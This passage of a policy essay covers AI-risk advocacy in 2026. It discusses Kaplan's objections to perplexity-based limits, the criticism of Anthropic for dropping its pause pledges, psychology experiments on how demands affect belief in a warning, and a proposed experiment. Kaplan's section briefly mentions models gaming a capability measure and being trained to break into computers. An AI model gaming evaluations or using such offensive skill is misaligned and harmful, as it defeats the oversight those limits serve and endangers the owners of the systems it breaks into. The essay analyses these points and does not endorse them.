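On 4 December Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

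The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A limit on prediction would therefore still allow this training, and companies under competitive pressure would use it. This training also best fits MIRI's account of the danger, because it rewards skill at getting past obstacles. A badly chosen limit could therefore push developers towards the systems its supporters fear most.

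Kaplan gave technical reasons for his objections that other researchers can check, and he made the proposal easier to try by publishing his company's figures. Senator Blumenthal's old complaint about companies that favour rules, "but not those rules", therefore may not fit him. If Anthropic suggests a better measure, it will be clearer whether the company wanted an agreement.

| | Does it bind? | What it forbids | By when |
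|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown calls, 12 September | No | Nothing by themselves | No common date |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No, the commitments are voluntary | Nothing, but it calls for safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Nothing, but it promises some outside testing and shared alerts | No deadlines |
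| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Not unless laboratories adopt it | Would forbid passing a capability limit without adequate safeguards | No limit yet in force |

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years. Nobody would license a power station or an airline that had such a risk of killing even just its own customers. By that estimate, the demand in the last row is the right kind of measure. The promises in the two rows above it, which companies have actually made, could reduce the danger only indirectly, by revealing something that led to stronger measures.

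### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. It now accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the center's newsletter.

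Critics usually charge that a company's policy demands are too modest for its warnings. By autumn 2026 this no longer fitted Anthropic very well, because the company had asked for a power to block dangerous models, a mechanism for a global pause and a slowdown across the industry. The new statement instead compares the warning with the company's own conduct. This is a harder test in one way, because a company controls its conduct but not Congress.

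The organisers' main evidence was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, the company had promised to stop if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. California's SB 53 did not prevent the change, since it lets developers relax their published safeguards.

The case for the decision is the same one Anthropic makes about slowdowns generally, that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Coxon, who joined a few months later, described the company's thinking similarly, writing that its staff understood the stakes but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In the two-company model, a firm in this position would slow down with others but not alone. Such a firm will probably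 break a promise to stop by itself, so withdrawing the promise beforehand is at least honest.

METR's 2023 exception for companies whose rivals were racing ahead required them to lobby hard for regulation and admit that their work was no longer safe. Anthropic has done a fair part of this. It campaigned for stronger rules, and the head of its alignment work told the public that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. But METR meant the exception as a last resort in an emergency. Anthropic removed its commitments four months before it called for a coordinated mechanism in June. In the meantime, it could have kept a conditional promise to pause whenever its main rivals did, which Demis Hassabis had offered to support at Davos in January.

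The November statement is a weaker claim than it seems, because a company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be safe. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company, a C+, but only a D+ for existential safety, the same as OpenAI. Coxon called Anthropic the most responsible of the companies and resigned from it anyway. Hubinger's admission comes close to conceding the point. The statement adds an accusation of hypocrisy, but the signatories cannot all mean the same thing by it. Accelerationists think Anthropic should stop issuing the warnings, while safety researchers think it should stop building the models.

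In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had kept all policy out of the extinction statement so as not to dilute it. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that he was now calling for a pause in the training of frontier models. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". MIRI's treaty had met much the same objection.

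Anthropic had already made its position public when the statement appeared. In September, Huamani reported that the company was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Outsiders can check whether it does so only when it gives up something it wanted, such as a release date, while its competitors carry on. Coxon did not think Anthropic had failed this test yet, but he was worried about the future and told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The commitments Anthropic dropped in February were about what it would do under that pressure.

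## Experiments on how demands affect belief in a danger

Nate Soares thinks audiences can tell when a speaker is holding something back, so a small demand makes a warning of extinction look insincere. The drafter of SB 1047 who argued with him thinks that asking for slightly too much can make a bill fail. Psychologists have tested some closely related claims about how listeners react, mostly in experiments on climate change, crime or health. The few experiments on AI have mainly varied the warning rather than the demand.

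### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of it, three on the environment and one on crime. They suspected that American Republicans doubt environmental science partly because the remedies they usually hear about involve government regulation.

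In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then considered either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market policy, such as one relying on new green technology. Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise that much, against 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' belief did not depend on the policy they read about. The experiments were fairly small, with between 120 and 188 participants.

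Liberals also take a danger less seriously when they dislike the remedy. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that, in the crime study, liberals were much more concerned about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce such violence than after reading that gun control would increase it.

These results are the most direct experimental evidence for the worry about large demands. Troy Campbell said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". For someone who has invested in AI companies, a treaty banning the next generation of models can be more immediately threatening than the danger it is meant to prevent.

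However, Campbell and Kay varied the kind of remedy, not its size. Even a disclosure rule is government regulation, and Ted Cruz was objecting to AI regulation in general before SB 1047 existed, so a campaigner may gain very little by shrinking a demand to suit someone like him. The effect also appeared only in people whose politics conflicted with the remedy. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, so a demand to slow it may put off fewer of them than a carbon tax does, at least until one party adopts the cause.

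A more charitable explanation of the climate result is that a Republican who sees a carbon tax attached to a forecast may guess that the forecaster is a political opponent, and so trust the forecast less. Campaigners face the same problem under either explanation, but if this one is right, a different messenger could help.

### Advice and conduct

In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) asked whether people discount climate researchers who don't follow their own advice. They ran two large online surveys of Americans, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants read about researchers who personally used different amounts of energy, rated their credibility, and said how likely they themselves were to fly less, save energy at home and take public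 transport.

Participants found researchers who used less energy more credible, and were more willing to follow the advice of researchers they found credible. It made little difference whether the researcher was a man or a woman. Participants' politics also affected their attitudes towards the researchers. The main limit is that participants reported their intentions just after reading, and it is easy to state an intention without acting on it. The surveys also did not establish whether a scientist's private conduct matters to legislators.

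The surveys support the mismatch charge only by analogy. The researchers in them had failed to take their own advice, whereas a person who warns of extinction and asks for a disclosure rule may be following theirs. A closer parallel is a company that warns against self-improving AI while building it, as the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of doing in November 2026. In that comparison, Jacob Coxon's resignation would correspond to a researcher giving up flying.

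One detail of the surveys is awkward for Soares's charge. *No One's Perfect*, the researchers' own account in Behavioral Scientist, reports that participants cared more about energy use at home than about flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's footprint. People evidently noticed inconsistency without weighing how much each kind of conduct mattered. Soares's charge depends on listeners judging that annual reports are far too small a remedy for extinction, and many may have no idea how much good annual reports do.

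The same team later found that advocates' footprints also affected support for the public policies they recommended. Advocates who had reduced a large footprint lost much less credibility. If this carries over to AI, a company that has been racing could win back some trust by visibly slowing down.

### Telling frightened people what they can do

A fear appeal is a message that warns people what will happen if they ignore its recommendations. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health topics, from smoking to flossing. Each study compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

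They express the results as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The overall d was 0.29. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. A message with no effect would give 50%.

Some messages included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. These messages had about twice the effect of messages without one, with a d of 0.43 compared with 0.21. The corresponding percentages are about 67% and 58%. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

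They acknowledge that messages with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in further ways, because most of the original studies did not vary the statement alone. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had used a stricter test, accepting only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Both analyses support attaching a remedy to a warning, but they differ on whether a warning without one does any good.

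This gives some support to the journalists who complained that Coxon had left his readers with nothing to do, but it does not show how much a campaigner should ask for. A disclosure rule does well on the first half of efficacy, because a voter can ask a senator to support a bill that might pass. By MIRI's account it fails the second half, because it would not prevent extinction. A treaty does well on the second half by the same account, but badly on the first, because a voter can do little to bring one about. The health studies also mostly recommend things that people can do for themselves, such as getting vaccinated, whereas individuals cannot protect themselves against superintelligence.

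Another result is relevant to people who soften their warnings to avoid frightening listeners away. In 21 samples, researchers had compared a highly frightening message with a moderately frightening one, and the average difference in effect was close to zero (d = −0.05). The margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still do appreciable harm or good.

Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that a warning from a respected institution would persuade more people than one from a company with something to gain, but they could not test this because too few of the studies described who gave the warning. Their work therefore leaves open whether a warning is less persuasive when it comes from the head of an AI company.

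### Radical demands and radical tactics

Campaigners for modest laws sometimes hope that more radical campaigners will make them look reasonable, and sometimes fear that the radicals will discredit everyone. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both ideas in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Unlike most earlier researchers, they separated what a radical group demands from how it behaves.

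Everyone in the climate experiment first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Depending on the version, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Participants then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The averages below are participants' support for this second group, out of 100.

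| | First group makes a moderate demand | First group makes a radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| First group is peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| First group uses violence | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Violence by the first group raised support for the moderates by about four points, apparently because it made the moderates look less radical by contrast. The radical demand made no detectable difference. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that its true effect was between a loss of two points and a gain of three. A radical demand also left support for the moderates unchanged in the animal rights experiment, though it made people identify with them slightly more.

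The group that made the radical demand lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when it wanted better farm conditions and less meat-eating, and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals. Radical tactics, such as dousing streets with blood, reduced its support by only about half as much.

This supports the worry about large demands, but only for the person or group that makes them. It does not support the worry that a campaign for a treaty would also hurt other people's audit bills. A peaceful campaign for a ban would not help those bills by making audits look moderate, either. Even the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed would probably count as part of his demand, because he was proposing that governments carry them out, not threatening to do it himself.

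This finding may not apply to AI, for several reasons. Participants judged the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues think may have encouraged them to see a contrast. They also rated their support for a group, not their belief in a danger. Ending all use of fossil fuels within a year would stop most of the world's transport, so people may have rejected that demand because it seemed impossible, not because it was large. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would prohibit something that nobody has yet.

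In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found less consistent effects of radical tactics. They gave 485 people a fake newspaper article about protests against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 people one about an American campaign against fracking. A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the second. Neither experiment tested radical demands separately, so the only evidence that such demands do not affect support for moderates comes from Simpson and colleagues.

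### Experiments on warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group read none.

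The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

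This is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn frankly, because a few headlines moved opinion slightly in the intended direction and did no clear damage to other causes. But participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. The headlines also contained no demands, so the result supports neither side of the dispute about demands.

People can believe a warning without acting on it, and warnings of extinction do badly at prompting action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several kinds of AI risk on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives.

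A British trial from March 2026 reached a similar result with more people. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results on an index where environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to one another and are not percentages of people who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

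Both studies support the approach of campaigners like John Sherman, who fear extinction but begin with jobs and data centres. They also bear on how much campaigners should demand. If readers of every version saw the same petition, those who had read about extinction were asked to respond to it with ordinary regulation. Some may have declined to sign because the danger seemed remote, and others because the remedy seemed too small to help. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it varied the harm but not the petition.

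Consultants have also looked at the order in which a speaker should raise the dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show whether they liked what they heard. The message that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. It ended in support for "safety guardrails", which could mean a disclosure rule or something much stronger. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the message is promising but unproven.

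The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) varies the demand itself in a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. A majority preferred measures to make AI safe over either an outright ban or no rules at all. The institute also changed the wording of its questions to see whether the preferences held. Like the CBS News poll of September, this poll mildly supports the worry about large demands. But it measures which policy people prefer, and someone can dislike a ban without finding the warning that came with it less believable.

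The closest thing to a test of how people respond to a warning from someone who makes a very large demand was a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares summarised the case that AI could cause human extinction in about 13 minutes, and a two-sided conversation and questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered the same survey before and after. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Soares's well-known wish for a worldwide ban had not stopped this audience from taking his warning seriously. However, they had chosen to attend, and no second audience heard the same talk from someone who wanted only audits.

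### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment in which people get the same extinction warning with either a small or a large demand and then say whether they think the speaker means it. Such an experiment would not be hard to design, and one may exist, but neither side seems to cite it.

Participants would read a short statement by an AI scientist. Half would read that AI could well kill everyone within ten years, and the other half that it could cause serious accidents. Within each half, the scientist would ask for a disclosure rule in some statements, a treaty banning superintelligence in others, and nothing in the rest. The statements should be equally long and detailed, so that a treaty does not seem more serious just because it takes longer to explain.

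The milder warning is necessary because people may simply find anyone who asks for a treaty more passionate, whatever the danger. The mismatch charge makes a narrower claim, that a small demand looks especially suspicious next to an extinction warning. If S is the average rating of the speaker's sincerity, the number to calculate is

M = [S(extinction, treaty) − S(extinction, disclosure)] − [S(accidents, treaty) − S(accidents, disclosure)]

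Suppose ratings are out of 100 and, in an invented example, the scientist who warns of extinction scores 62 when asking for the treaty and 50 when asking for the disclosure rule, while the one who warns of accidents scores 60 and 58. Then M is 12 − 2 = 10, and the charge is right about how audiences react. If M is close to zero, listeners do not draw the inference, even if it is reasonable.

Participants should also separately estimate the chance of extinction themselves. If large demands make a warning less believable, participants should give lower estimates when the scientist asks for the treaty than when the scientist asks for the disclosure rule. Both sides could be right, because participants might think the scientist who wants a treaty is completely sincere but somewhat irrational. The experimenters should also ask how much good each demand would do, since a participant who thinks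 published safety plans would solve the problem would see no mismatch between the warning and the disclosure rule.

Two more versions of the experiment would make the results more useful. In the first, the scientist would ask for the disclosure rule but add that it is not nearly enough, as Gary Marcus did when he supported SB 1047. If that sentence removed the suspicion, supporters of modest laws could protect their credibility just by adding it. In the second, the speaker would run an AI company, which would show whether listeners find a request for a treaty more convincing from someone whose business it would hurt than from a campaigner.

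To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. M is a difference between two differences, so detecting an M of that size takes twice as many, about 780 per group. The basic version has six groups and therefore needs roughly 4,700 people, close to the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Social Change Lab's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, allowed $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, recruiting 4,700 would cost less than $40,000.

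An online sample would still be weak evidence about legislators, who hear more requests than most people and may judge them differently. ControlAI's lists of supporters cannot provide better evidence, but a campaign could get it by randomising its first email. Half the politicians would receive the extinction warning with a request to support binding regulation, and the other half would receive the same warning with a request to support a ban. To avoid deceiving anyone, the campaign would have to want both policies. It would count everyone it emailed, including those who never replied. If about 10% normally agree to a meeting, 750 politicians in each half would probably be enough to detect a fall to 6%. American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, so they could supply a sample of that size.
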